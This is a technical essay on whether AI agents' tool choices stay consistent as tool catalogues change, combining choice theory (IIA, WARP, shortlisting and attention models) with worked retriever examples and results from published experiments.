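Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, used clones to test which theory better describes a model called Jev. Jev takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. The options in this preregistered study were labels for customer requests or news articles, not tools.

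For each text, the researchers took the right label, A, and the wrong label that Jev rated highest, B. They first asked Jev to choose between these two, then added a third label, which was unrelated to the subject, drawn at random from the same set, similar to A, similar to B, or a paraphrase of B. They used every order of the three labels and repeated calls to separate real shifts from random variation. The main results cover texts where A and B each had at least a 5 per cent probability in a preliminary run, because the odds are hard to measure when one label has nearly all the probability.

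Every kind of added label changed the odds between A and B. On the two sets of customer requests, the natural logarithm of the odds typically shifted by 0.20 to 0.52 nats, which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.22 to 1.68. Even an unrelated label, which received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability, produced a shift of 0.20 to 0.23 nats. Substitution between labels can't plausibly explain that shift, so it is better evidence of inconsistency than the larger shift from a paraphrase.

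The table shows what happened when the researchers added the paraphrase, with average probabilities in per cent.

| | Right label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.6 | 34.4 | – |
| After, by Luce's rule | about 49 | about 25.5 | about 25.5 |
| After, by elimination by aspects | 65.6 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| After, as measured | 64.0 | 23.6 | 12.4 |

The right label kept almost all its probability, much as elimination by aspects predicts. But the wrong label and its paraphrase split their share unevenly, so Jev treated them as close substitutes rather than the same option. In a quarter of cases, the paraphrase scored higher than the original wording.

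The shift grew with the number of options. When the added labels came from other subjects, it rose from 0.26 nats with 4 options to 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255, enough to multiply or divide the odds by 2.8. With related labels, it reached 0.80. Accuracy changed much less, falling from 85.3 to 81.4 per cent with unrelated labels and from 85.4 to 83.9 per cent with related ones. The odds can therefore change a lot without changing the top choice. On one set of requests, adding a single label changed the top choice in 5 to 6 per cent of cases, or 15 per cent when the label was a paraphrase. Repeating an identical call changed it in 1 per cent.

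Rajput and colleagues could remove the effect by asking a separate yes/no question about each label. Adding labels then shifted the odds by no more than 0.02 nats. But the label with the highest "yes" score was right 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's ordinary choice. With 128 options, it was right 69.3 per cent of the time, compared with 84.9 per cent for the ordinary choice. Showing the alternatives together probably helps Jev distinguish similar labels, so a more accurate choice may require some dependence on which other labels are shown.

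### How far does this apply to tools?

Jev is one specialised model, and the options in this test were short labels without the descriptions and inputs that tools have. General-purpose language models may be less stable. Rajput and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small general-purpose model that read all the labels in its prompt. Adding one label shifted its odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats.

Two studies of other kinds of choice also suggest that removing one option can change the odds between the others. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about the importance of family. A model might answer "very important" 84 per cent of the time and "not very important" 7 per cent, odds of twelve to one. After "not at all important", an answer it hardly ever chose, is removed, the figures might be 75 and 15 per cent, or five to one.

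Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than both of the others. They scored how much this changed the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change and 0.5 means that the odds tripled or fell to a third. The seven open-weight models averaged between 0.12 and 0.92. The strength of the models' preferences was unstable, but the order in which they ranked the options was mostly stable. None of the models tested preferred a portfolio with both a lower return and higher risk, and they seldom preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

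*BiasBusters* reports the closest experiment for tools, a small one that showed Qwen3 235B subsets of two, three or four of the five tools for judging the sentiment of a text. The unevenness of the model's choices depended more on which tools were listed than on how many. But a consistent model could produce the same result, since some pairs of tools are more evenly matched than others. A test of IIA would have to compare the odds of choosing one tool over another across different lists that include both.

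### What a shortlist of close substitutes should do

Judging from these experiments, the model should usually choose the tool that clearly fits the request best, whatever the order of the shortlist and whatever else is on it. Its choice among close substitutes should be much less stable. Reordering the list could change it, and so could adding a tool that the model rarely calls. A clone should take most of its calls from the tool it copies, but probably not exactly half of that tool's calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly concludes that, in systems that send requests to tools, an update to the catalogue can change the choice between tools that the update didn't touch.

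Retrieval makes such shortlists more likely, because a retriever picks tools that resemble the request and therefore often resemble each other. In the catalogue that ToolEX relabelled, most steps had more than one suitable tool. If the shortlist is sorted by retriever score, a model that favours the first position will often call the retriever's top choice, even if it would show no preference if the tools were in random order.

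Choosing a tool by its position or wording does little harm if the tools are interchangeable. It matters more when they differ in something the definitions leave out, such as price or reliability, because the model can then pick the worse tool every time.

A direct test would use groups of interchangeable tools like those in *BiasBusters*. For each request, researchers would run the model many times with the tools in every order, then add another tool and check whether the odds between the original tools change. They would do this once with a clone of an original tool and once with a tool unrelated to the request. A shift in the odds may be sensible after adding the clone, but it is not sensible after adding the unrelated tool.

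## Can two consistent stages produce an inconsistent choice?

A retriever and a model can each follow a fixed ranking of the tools and still form a system that violates WARP. This happens when the shortlist holds two or more tools and the retriever fills it with tools that the model ranks below one left out. An agent's calls can therefore look inconsistent even if the model's ranking never changes.

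To isolate this effect, suppose that the request and the search query stay the same, that neither ranking has ties, and that the order of the shortlist doesn't affect the model's choice. In real models the order often does affect the choice, which can add to the inconsistency.

### A reversal with three tools

A user asks for tomorrow's weather on a mountain summit. Tool A gives regional forecasts, B gives hourly forecasts for the nearest town, and C gives forecasts by altitude. The retriever ranks A first, B second and C third, because C's description is the least like the request. The model reads the full definitions and ranks C first, B second and A third. The shortlist holds two tools.

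| Catalogue | Shortlist | Tool the system calls |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | B |
| A, C | A, C | C |
| B, C | B, C | C |
| A, B, C | A, B | B |

The last two rows violate WARP. The system calls C when the catalogue has only B and C, but calls B when it has all three. C beats each rival in a pair and still loses in the full catalogue, so no single ranking of the tools fits all four choices.

When A joins the catalogue, it takes C's place on the shortlist, and the model picks the better of the two tools it sees.

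### When the system is consistent

A rival is a blocker of a tool if the retriever ranks the rival above the tool but the model ranks the rival below it. In the example, C has two blockers (A and B), B has one (A), and A has none.

When k is at least 2, the system satisfies WARP on all possible catalogues if and only if every tool has fewer than k blockers.

**If a tool has k or more blockers, WARP fails.** Let x be such a tool, and suppose the catalogue contains only x and k of its blockers. The retriever ranks all k blockers above x, so they fill the shortlist, and the model picks one of them, y. If the catalogue is then reduced to x and y, both fit on the shortlist because k is at least 2, and the model picks x, which it ranks above y. The system has therefore chosen y over x from the first catalogue and x over y from the second, which violates WARP.

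**If every tool has fewer than k blockers, WARP holds.** For any catalogue, let x be the tool the model ranks highest. The model ranks every other tool below x, so any tool the retriever ranks above x is a blocker. There are fewer than k of these, so x is among the retriever's top k, and the model picks it. The system therefore always picks the tool the model ranks highest in the whole catalogue, so its choices follow a single ranking.

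The proof rules out a consistent compromise between the two rankings. If k is at least 2, the system either chooses as the model would from the whole catalogue or violates WARP somewhere. When a catalogue has only two tools, the retriever passes both to the model, so the system's choice follows the model's ranking. To be consistent, its choices from larger catalogues must follow that ranking too.

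Choices can be consistent even when the two rankings differ. Suppose the retriever ranks three tools A, B, C and the model ranks them B, C, A. The retriever's top tool is the model's last, but B and C each have only one blocker (A, which the retriever ranks above them and the model ranks below them), so a shortlist of two produces consistent choices.

For shortlists of two or more tools, the minimum length that guarantees consistency is one more than the largest number of blockers any tool has. If the two rankings are exact opposites, every other tool blocks the retriever's last tool, so only a shortlist as long as the catalogue guarantees consistency.

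It is also possible to work out how often two unrelated rankings would meet the condition. The tool in place i of the retriever's ranking has i − 1 tools above it. If the model's ranking is random, the number of these that it ranks below the tool is equally likely to be anything from 0 to i − 1. The chance that there are fewer than k is therefore k/i for each place after the kth. These chances are independent, so for n tools (with n at least k) they multiply to:

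P(consistent) = k! × k^(n − k) / n!

With a shortlist of five, this gives 83 per cent for 6 tools, 10 per cent for 10 tools and less than two in a million for 20. Real retrievers and models agree far more than random rankings do, because both depend on how well a tool fits the request. A system can also fail the condition without any visible reversal, since an agent encounters only a few of the possible catalogues.

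A violation may be minor or serious. The tool the system picks is better, by the model's ranking, than the other k − 1 tools on the shortlist, but it could be worse than every tool left off it. With 1,000 tools and a shortlist of five, the system could pick the tool that the model ranks 996th. If the model's ranking is fixed, a longer shortlist cannot make the choice worse, because it includes everything on the shorter one. In experiments, though, models often choose less accurately from longer lists.

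### One tool, or a fixed threshold

A shortlist of one is always consistent, and so is a fixed threshold whenever at least one tool passes it. But in both cases, the system's choices can misrepresent the model's preferences. Suppose the retriever scores A, B and C at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the model still ranks them C, B, A. The table shows which tool the system calls under different rules.

| Catalogue | All tools shown | k = 1 | k = 2 | Threshold of 0.5 |
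|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | B | A | B | B |
| A, C | C | A | C | A |
| B, C | C | B | C | B |
| A, B, C | C | A | B | B |
| Ranking that fits | C, B, A | A, B, C | None | B, A, C |

With one place on the shortlist, the model has nothing to compare, so the calls follow the retriever's ranking, which in this case is the exact reverse of the model's. Geng and Ozbay (2019), in *Choice with Limited Capacity*, study choosers who consider every option up to some limit and discard some when there are more. They prove that a chooser with room for one option can make the same choices as one who considers everything. Consistent choices alone therefore can't show whether the model compared any tools.

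This guarantee for k = 1 fails if the developer also keeps some tools loaded. Say a general web search tool is always loaded, and the retriever adds one deferred tool, ranking A above C. The model prefers C to web search and web search to A. With all three in the catalogue, the retriever adds A, and the model calls web search. Without A, the retriever adds C, and the model calls C. Removing a tool the model didn't call has therefore reversed its choice between web search and C.

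A fixed threshold judges each tool separately. *Filtering Down to Size* (Emenuga, 2023) calls this property "Independence of Others", meaning that a chooser either always considers an option when it is available or never does. Choices made this way cannot form a cycle, and a single utility function can represent them. If an agent picks x from one catalogue and y from another, and both catalogues contain both tools, then x and y both pass the threshold. The model therefore sees both tools each time, and with a fixed ranking it cannot choose x over y in one case and y over x in the other.

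The drawback is that a tool below the threshold looks worthless. In the table, C loses to both rivals, although the model would pick it over either if it were retrieved. Raising C's score from 0.4 to 0.5, perhaps by editing a few words of its description, would move it from last place to first.

If no tool passes the threshold, the system's choices stay consistent if it shows either the whole catalogue or only the retriever's top tool, because tools that pass still come ahead of the rest, and the rest follow one fixed ranking. If it instead shows the retriever's top two or more tools, the three-tool reversal can return among tools below the threshold. The reversal can also return among tools above the threshold if the filter limits how many tools can pass.

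Consistency is also a poor measure of how well the system's choices match the model's preferences. A shortlist of two is the only inconsistent rule in the table, but it selects the tool the model ranks highest in three of the four catalogues. The threshold does so in one catalogue, and a shortlist of one does so in none. A developer who switched from k = 2 to k = 1 to remove the reversal would get worse choices by the model's own ranking.

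### Why this is not a "rational shortlist"

Economists' well-known theory of shortlisting doesn't cover the three-tool example. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) describes the rational shortlist method, in which the chooser applies two criteria in a fixed order. Each criterion compares options in pairs and may leave some pairs undecided. The chooser removes every option that another available option beats on the first criterion, then uses the second to pick from what is left.

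One of their examples is an arbitrator who must choose among allocations a, b and c. The first criterion is Pareto dominance: one allocation dominates another if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Here c dominates a, and no other pair is ranked. The second criterion is fairness, which ranks a above b and b above c. The arbitrator therefore picks c over a by dominance, and a over b and b over c by fairness. These choices form a cycle, although both criteria are sensible and never change.

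A retriever could do the same by hiding an outdated tool whenever its replacement is in the catalogue. Let a be the outdated tool and c its replacement, and suppose the model ranks a above b and b above c. The system then chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that a pattern of choices fits their method exactly when it meets two conditions. The first is Expansion, the earlier condition on combining two menus. The second is Weak WARP, under which a chooser who picks x over y from the pair, and also picks x from a larger menu containing both, must not pick y from any menu in between. In their illustration, someone who picks steak when the only dishes are steak and fish, and still picks steak when the menu also has a large selection of pizzas, does not switch to fish when the selection of pizzas is small.

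A top-k filter with fixed rankings satisfies Weak WARP. If x reaches the shortlist in a large catalogue, it also reaches the shortlist in any smaller catalogue that contains it, because removing other tools never lowers its rank. The model then has x available and does not pick y over it. But the three-tool example violates Expansion, because the system picks C from {A, C} and from {B, C} but picks B from {A, B, C}.

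The two theories set different conditions for removing an option. A rational shortlist removes an option only if a single rival is enough to eliminate it. If A alone could remove C from the full catalogue, it would also remove C when only those two are available, as would B. A top-2 filter removes C because two tools rank above it, although neither could keep it off the list alone.

Manzini and Mariotti discuss the same pattern with three routes to work. The commuter chooses one route over each of the others when only two are open, but takes a different route when all three are open. They use this example to show that evidence could refute their theory, and add that the theory could not explain these choices even if the commuter applied more than two criteria.

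Top-k systems have the opposite limitation. When k is at least 2, they can't produce a cycle among pairs, because choices from pairs follow the model's ranking. Geng and Ozbay prove that, for choices with no such cycles, Expansion holds exactly when WARP does. So if a top-k system with fixed rankings violates WARP, it must also violate Expansion. If a developer finds a cycle among pairs even though both tools reached the model each time, the top-k cut cannot be the cause.

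Weak WARP also lets the choice between two options reverse at most once as the catalogue grows, as Bhardwaj and Manocha (2021) point out in *Choice by Rejection*. They propose another shortlisting model that allows two reversals. In their example, a hiring committee prefers x to y, switches to y when z applies, and returns to x when w applies as well. A top-k filter with fixed rankings can't do this, so if adding tools moves an agent's calls from C to B and then back to C, either the retriever's ranking or the model's must have changed.

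### What the reversal reveals

Under standard revealed preference theory, the four choices in the three-tool example contradict each other. If we allow that the chooser may not have considered every option, the same choices become evidence about its preferences. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, build a theory on this idea. They assume that removing an option the chooser wasn't considering leaves the set of considered options unchanged. A rule with this property is an attention filter:

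Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

Here S is the menu and Γ(S) is the set of options the chooser considers. A top-k filter qualifies, because removing a tool below the cut doesn't change which tools are above it. Masatlioglu and colleagues list "top N" rules as examples, including a shopper who looks only at the first page of search results.

The system picks B from the full catalogue, but picks C when A is removed. The shortlist must therefore have changed, so A must have been on the original one. The system picked B over A from that shortlist, so the model prefers B to A. In general, if removing an unchosen option changes the choice, the chooser prefers the original choice to the removed option.

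The switch between B and C reveals a preference between B and A, but under this theory alone, the ranking of B and C remains unknown. The same four choices would also fit a chooser who ranks B above C and C above A but notices B only when A is present. Marketing researchers call this pattern the attraction effect, in which adding an option that nobody picks moves people from one existing option to another. Some suggest that the added option gives people a reason to prefer the one it resembles. In the agent, the same pattern arises because the shortlist has only two places.

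*When more is less* (2017), by Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues, studies people who overlook options when there are too many and can choose worse as a result. Its theory of limited consideration assumes instead that an option that gets attention in a large menu also gets it in any smaller menu that contains it. The system picked B from the full catalogue, so B was on that shortlist. Under this assumption, B must also be on the shortlist for {B, C}. The system picked C from that shortlist, so the model prefers C to B.

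A top-k filter satisfies both assumptions, which together let an observer infer the model's full ranking, C over B over A, from one reversal. An observer who knows how the filter works can therefore learn more from apparently inconsistent choices than from consistent ones.

The assumption about attention can reverse a conclusion about which option is better for the chooser. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a shopper who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which holds two products. She ranks the products t, x, z, y, from best to worst. The shop puts y and z in the first aisle whenever it has them, never puts x beside y, and puts t there only if space remains. She never buys x when y is in stock, and she buys y when only x and y are available. Under a rule proposed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, y is better for her than x, even though she ranks x higher.

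Removing products one at a time gives the right answer. With all four in stock, she buys z. Without y she buys x, so she prefers z to y. If z then sells out too, she buys t, so she prefers x to z, and therefore x to y. A retriever that avoids listing two similar tools together could mislead an observer in the same way, because it may always drop the one the model prefers.

### Two finalists and a winner

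For k = 2, *Choosing the two finalists* (Eliaz, Richter and Rubinstein, 2011) studies how a chooser might reduce a menu to at most two options, and gives axioms for three procedures. The first takes the top two options from a single ranking, as a top-2 filter does. The second takes the best and the worst. The third takes the best option from each of two rankings.

A hybrid retriever could use this last procedure by taking the top tool from BM25 and the top tool from an embedding search. In the earlier restaurant example, these would be create_table and reserve_restaurant. The shortlist would then include the right tool, which merging the two rankings left out.

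Bajraj and Ülkü (2013), in *Choosing two Finalists and the Winner*, add the final choice. Their chooser shortlists the top two options by one ranking and picks the winner by another, just as the system in the three-tool example does. They give four axioms that together describe every pattern of choices such a chooser can produce. The axioms rely on the ideas of a "choice reverser", an option whose removal changes the choice, and a "hidden choice", the option the chooser picks once the original choice is gone. In the full catalogue of the example, A is a reverser and C is the hidden choice.

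An outsider who could test enough catalogues could also learn the length of the shortlist, k, from the system's choices, without access to the retriever. In Geng and Ozbay's model, the smallest menu that reverses a choice between two options has one more option than the chooser can consider. The same holds for a top-k filter with k of at least 2. The system shows no reversals in catalogues of up to k tools, because the retriever passes every tool to the model. If some tool has k or more blockers, a reversal appears in a catalogue of k + 1 tools.

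Another of Geng and Ozbay's results, on what they call "top-k shortlisting", does not carry over to a retriever that keeps the top k tools from a ranked list. They find that top-k shortlisting allows at most one reversal unless there are exactly four options. In their version, fixed pairwise comparisons decide which options to remove and must leave exactly k in every menu larger than k, which is very restrictive. In a ranked list, whether a tool is kept depends on how many others rank above it. If the retriever and the model rank five tools in opposite orders and k = 2, the system misses the model's top-ranked tool in all 16 catalogues of three or more tools.

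### How much can choices reveal?

These theories reveal preferences only when choices are inconsistent, because choices that satisfy WARP could come from a chooser that considered every option or from one that considered only the option it picked.

Freer and Nosratabadi (2024), in *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, measured how serious this problem is in practice. They examined limited attention, limited consideration, the rational shortlist method and a version of that method with a stricter first criterion. The data came from an earlier experiment in which 113 students at Waseda University in Japan chose between payment plans. Each of the ten plans split 2,400 yen into instalments over five months. Every student made 20 choices from menus of two to eight plans.

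Ten plans make 45 possible pairs. Ordinary revealed preference theory, which assumes that people consider the whole menu, identified the preferred plan in 63 per cent of pairs on average. The best of the four two-stage theories did so in 2 per cent, or about one pair per student. Each average covers only the students whose choices fitted that theory, and ordinary theory fitted just a third of students, so the figures describe different groups. That difference alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

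Freer and Nosratabadi then assumed that students always considered at least two plans. This raised the share of revealed pairs to about 20 per cent, whichever two-stage theory they used, and hardly changed how many students each theory fitted. They conclude that assuming a minimum number of considered options helps much more than assuming a detailed theory of how people build their shortlists.

An agent's preferences are easier to study because the developer usually sets k, the number of tools retrieved. If k is at least 2 and the catalogue has only two tools, the retriever always passes both to the model, and the model's choice shows which it prefers. Testing all 45 pairs of ten tools would reveal the whole ranking, as long as the ranking is stable. The students' choices revealed less, partly because only six of their 20 menus were pairs.

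A developer can also log the shortlists the retriever returns to find out which tools the model considered, much as Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest using eye-tracking to find out what people considered. In the three-tool example, the log would contain two shortlists. The model picked B from A and B, and C from B and C. These choices don't contradict each other, because both fit the ranking C, B, A.

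### Adding chance

So far, each catalogue has produced the same shortlist every time. Manzini and Mariotti published a model in 2014 in which the chooser's ranking is fixed but attention is random. Each option x has its own probability γ(x) of entering the consideration set, independently of the others. The chooser picks the best option that enters, or nothing if none does. The probability of choosing x from a menu S is:

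P(x from S) = γ(x) × Π (1 − γ(y))

The product runs over every option y in S that ranks above x. The chooser picks x only if x enters the set and no better option does.

Suppose the model ranks C first, D second and B third, and the retriever includes them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. With only B and C in the catalogue, the system calls C half the time. It calls B when the retriever includes B but not C, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If D is added to the catalogue, the system calls B only when the retriever includes B and leaves out both C and D, so the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27.

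| Outcome | Catalogue of B and C | With D added |
|---|---|---|
| Calls C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Calls D | – | 0.20 |
| Calls B | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Calls nothing | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The odds of B against C fall from 0.9 to 0.54, so IIA fails. Luce's rule would have kept them at 0.9. The model's ranking and the chances that B and C reach the model haven't changed. The odds fall because the model ranks D below C but above B, so D takes calls from B but not from C.

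In this model, adding a tool changes the relative odds of two existing tools only if it ranks between them, because it then lowers the probability of choosing the lower-ranked tool but not the higher-ranked one. If the new tool ranks above both, it cuts their probabilities by the same proportion, and if it ranks below both, it changes neither. A developer can therefore infer the ranking from which tools lose calls. If adding D reduces calls to B but not to C, then D ranks below C and above B.

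Under independent random inclusion, adding a tool can't increase an existing tool's share of calls, because each new tool multiplies the old probabilities by 1 or less. Under a top-k filter it can, and in the three-tool example adding A raises B's share from zero to 100 per cent. If an existing tool's share grows after another tool joins the catalogue, competition for places on the shortlist can explain the increase, but independent random inclusion can't.

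Independence is a strong assumption for a retriever. It clearly fails under a top-k filter, because each tool that takes one of the k places keeps another tool out. It is more plausible for a threshold filter whose scores vary from run to run, but even there, rewording a search would probably raise or lower the scores of similar tools together.

Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2024) developed statistical methods for random attention when the options come in a list. With these methods, researchers can use the choices to at least partly infer the chooser's preferences and how often each option gets attention, even without knowing the list's order.

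Random inclusion can also affect the calls when the model has no preferences. Akchen and Mitrofanov study a chooser who forms a random consideration set and then picks from it with equal probability. They show that such choices have a distinctive symmetry, in which the share that option i loses when option j joins the menu equals the share that j loses when i joins.

With the inclusion probabilities above and a model that picks at random, adding D to a catalogue of B and C lowers B's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. Adding B to a catalogue of C and D lowers D's chance by the same amount. If the model instead ranks the tools C, D, B, adding D lowers B's chance by 18 points, but adding B does not lower D's. A developer could add each of two tools to a catalogue that contains the other and compare the drops. If the inclusion probabilities stay the same, unequal drops would rule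 out a model that picks at random from the tools the retriever shows it.

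## Does filtering restore consistency or hide inconsistency in the retriever?

Filtering partly restores consistency and partly hides inconsistency in the retriever. With a shortlist, the model sees fewer competing tools that could affect its choice, and most tools added to the catalogue never reach its prompt. But many retrievers score a tool partly by comparing it with the others, so a new tool can change the agent's choice without appearing on the shortlist. Researchers can't tell from the tool calls alone which stage caused the change, but they usually can if the shortlists are recorded too.

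### Why a shortlist might make choices steadier

When an agent's prompt lists the whole catalogue, every new tool changes the prompt and could affect the agent's choice. With an embedding retriever and a top-5 filter, a new tool that ranks sixth or lower leaves the prompt unchanged, because it doesn't change the other tools' scores. In a large catalogue, most additions therefore don't affect a given request.

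A shorter list should also weaken the menu effects that remain. In the experiment with Jev, the model that picks labels for texts, adding a label shifted the odds much more when the list was long. If tools follow the same pattern, a model should choose more consistently among 5 tools than among hundreds.

The large gain Babu and Iyer measured adds little to this case because their best filter left the model with almost no choice of tools.

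A newer experiment suggests that many models need little protection from irrelevant tools. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations, each a model with its surrounding software, on simulated office tasks. It always listed the needed tools and varied how many others appeared with them. Going from 8 tools to 128 lowered the success rate by 17.5 percentage points when the full list stayed visible, and by 12.3 points when the list shrank to the needed tools after the first correct call.

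Most of the 12.3-point loss came from a 1,024-token limit on each response, which some models reached before calling a tool when they were given the long list. In the six configurations where this happened most, raising the limit to 16,384 tokens cut the loss from 43.7 points to 2.7. Across all configurations, the loss was only 1.5 points in pairs of runs where neither run hit the limit. But at least one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, lost 18.1 points even though it hardly ever hit the limit.

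The extra tools in this test covered the wrong workspace, region or collection, and the request specified the right one, so the models could tell the tools apart. Filtering can help more when tools are close substitutes, but a retriever tends to put such tools on the same shortlist.

The same study also shows that filtering shifts the effect of a growing catalogue to the retriever. Xu and colleagues kept the retriever fixed, with a shortlist of 16, and enlarged the catalogue from 32 functions to 2,048. At the largest size, a word-matching retriever included the required tools in only 19.4 per cent of shortlists, while one that first picked a service and then ranked its tools did so in 77.8 per cent. Switching to another model could not help, because the retriever gave every model the same shortlist. These figures measure accuracy, but inconsistency can also enter through the retriever.

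### Equivalent tools crowd out different ones

*Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* found that tools with the same function are common. These tools tend to have similar descriptions and therefore similar scores.

Suppose a user wants to tell the team that the office is closed tomorrow. The retriever ranks three email tools first, a chat tool fourth and a calendar tool fifth, and the shortlist holds five tools. The model prefers chat, so the agent calls the chat tool. A developer then connects another email service with two more email tools, which also rank above chat. Five email tools now fill the shortlist, so the agent sends an email even though the model still prefers chat.

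A clone can therefore affect different tools at the two stages. When the model chooses, the clone should take most of its calls from the tool it copies. In the retriever, it displaces the last tool on the shortlist, which may do something else entirely. Each email tool is a blocker of the chat tool, in the previous section's terms, because the retriever ranks it higher and the model ranks it lower. With a shortlist of five, three blockers are too few to cause a reversal, but five are enough. A system can thus satisfy WARP for months and then violate it when someone connects a second email service.

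In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) measured how often deliberately added tools crowd suitable ones out of a shortlist. They added near-copies of existing tools to a catalogue of 300, five per round. The shortlist of ten contained no suitable tool in 21 per cent of trials after one round and 89 per cent after ten. A language model wrote the near-copies to compete for places and adjusted them after each round, so ordinary duplicates should displace suitable tools less often.

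### With BM25, the scores themselves can change

Crowding happens even if every score stays fixed. With BM25, a new tool can also change the scores of other tools, because BM25 gives a word more weight when fewer tools contain it.

Take the request "Email this receipt" and a catalogue of ten tools. Three of them contain a word from the request:

- A: "Sends any document by email."
- B: "Sends a receipt by text."
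- C: "Prints a receipt on paper."

All the descriptions have the same length, so each tool's score is the weight of the word it shares with the request. "Email" occurs in one description and "receipt" in two. The developer then adds five more tools that can send a document by email, and each of their descriptions contains the word "email" once.

| | 10 tools | 15 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "email" | ln(9.5 / 1.5 + 1) = 1.99 | ln(9.5 / 6.5 + 1) = 0.90 |
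| Weight of "receipt" | ln(8.5 / 2.5 + 1) = 1.48 | ln(13.5 / 2.5 + 1) = 1.86 |
| Shortlist of two | A, B | B, C |

(Ties go to the tool that joined the catalogue first.)

The order of A and B has reversed, although nobody edited either tool. The catalogue now has six tools that can email the receipt instead of one, but the shortlist, which used to include one, no longer has any. If the model prefers A to B and B to C, the agent used to email the receipt and now texts it.

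Further additions can reverse the order again. If the developer adds five more tools with the word "receipt", the weights become 1.17 for "email" and 1.03 for "receipt". A returns to the shortlist, and the agent can call it again. This double reversal happens because the retriever's ranking changes, and a top-k filter with fixed rankings couldn't produce it.

Even tools that share no word with the request can change the ranking, because BM25 also adjusts for the average length of the tool texts. Suppose one tool has "email" twice in a 12-word text and another has it once in a 4-word text. If the average length is 6 words, BM25 multiplies the weight of "email" by 1.08 for the longer text and 1.18 for the shorter one, so the shorter text ranks higher. If the developer then connects a server with long definitions that raise the average to 15, the multipliers become 1.53 and 1.49, and the longer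 text ranks higher.

A threshold doesn't help if the scores change. With a threshold of 1.5 in the receipt example, only A passes before the additions, and only B and C pass afterwards.

It is hard to say how often this happens. The weights change most when the catalogue is small or when many tools on one subject are added together. In a catalogue of thousands, one new tool hardly changes them. But connecting an MCP server can add dozens of tools about the same service, and a search over one user's connected tools may cover only a few hundred. Anthropic's tool search receives the whole catalogue with each request and searches it in memory. If the BM25 version takes its word counts from that catalogue, two users with different sets of tools could get different rankings of the tools they share.

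### Why the reversals become hard to interpret

The theories in the previous section can infer preferences from inconsistent choices if the shortlist meets certain conditions. The most important is the attention-filter condition, which requires that removing a tool that isn't on the shortlist leaves the shortlist unchanged. BM25 breaks this condition, because removing the five new email tools changes the shortlist from B and C to A and B, even though none of the five was shortlisted.

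The theory would lead to a false conclusion here. If the developer removes the five tools again, one at a time, the agent switches from B back to A at some point. The theory implies that the tool whose removal causes the switch was on the shortlist and that the model prefers B to it. In fact, the model never saw that tool and would have preferred it to B, since the user asked for an email.

The other condition, from the theory of limited consideration, fails too. It requires that a tool shortlisted from a large catalogue also be shortlisted from any smaller catalogue that contains it, but C is shortlisted with 15 tools and not with 10. Choices from two-tool catalogues are still reliable evidence.

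### Rules that compare the candidates

Several other retrieval methods depend on the candidates around a tool, some of them by design.

**Rank fusion.** Reciprocal rank fusion scores a tool by its position in two lists. Suppose tool A ranks first by BM25 and fourth by embeddings, while tool B ranks third and second. A scores 0.03202 and B scores 0.03200. A new tool is then added that ranks tenth by BM25 and third by embeddings, for a score of only 0.03016. It pushes A down to fifth by embeddings, which lowers A's score to 0.03178. B now ranks above A in the merged list, even though their order is unchanged in both original lists.

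A fast retriever may pass its top 50 candidates to a cross-encoder for reranking. The cross-encoder might put the retriever's 50th candidate first, but adding a new tool that the retriever ranks 20th would push that candidate down to 51st and out of the pool. The cross-encoder may then rank the new tool last, so that it never reaches the model either. This can happen even if the retriever's and cross-encoder's scores are fixed.

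In **listwise reranking**, a language model reads all the candidates together and orders them. This reranker is open to the same position and menu effects as a model choosing a tool, and it has to process the longer list so that the final model can receive a short one.

**Rescaled scores.** Some systems split a request into steps and then have to compare tool scores across steps. One method rescales each step's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A tool that scores 4 in a range from 3 to 5 gets 0.5. If the candidates for that step also include a poor match with a score of 1, the same tool gets 0.75 and may overtake a tool from another step.

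Yan and colleagues use a diversity rule to reduce crowding, lowering a tool's score when it overlaps with tools already on the list. If the other parts of the score are fixed, removing an unlisted tool leaves the list unchanged, so the attention-filter condition holds. Limited consideration can fail, because removing a listed tool may let in a rival that resembles another listed tool and lowers that tool's score enough to drop it from the list.

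HYSET, from Hong and colleagues, gives each set of tools a fixed score. If a retriever compared every possible set, removing a tool outside the winning set would not change the winner. But HYSET compares only sets drawn from 20 candidate tools, and a new tool that enters those 20 can displace a member of the best set.

| Rule | Unlisted tools never affect the list | Listed tools stay listed when others leave the catalogue |
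|---|---|---|
| Fixed scores, top k or threshold | Yes | Yes |
| BM25 with word counts from the catalogue | No | No |
| Rank fusion | No | No |
| Pool, then rerank | No | No |
| Diversity rule, other scores fixed | Yes | No |
| Best of all possible sets | Yes | No |

The search index can also cause inconsistency. Systems with very large collections often use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which finds similar vectors without comparing the request with every one. The search may miss some of the closest vectors, and adding or removing entries can change the path it takes and therefore which vectors it misses. In principle, the shortlist could then change even though every similarity score stays the same. This is the easiest of these problems to avoid, because most tool catalogues are small enough for an exact search.

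### What the calls alone can't reveal

Suppose an agent calls a tool for 36 per cent of the requests the tool could serve. The retriever may have shown the tool for 90 per cent of those requests and the model picked it in 40 per cent of the cases where it was shown, or the retriever may have shown it for 40 per cent and the model picked it in 90 per cent of those cases. The call rate is the same either way, but the tool's developer should try to make the tool more attractive to the model in the first case and easier for the retriever to find in the second.

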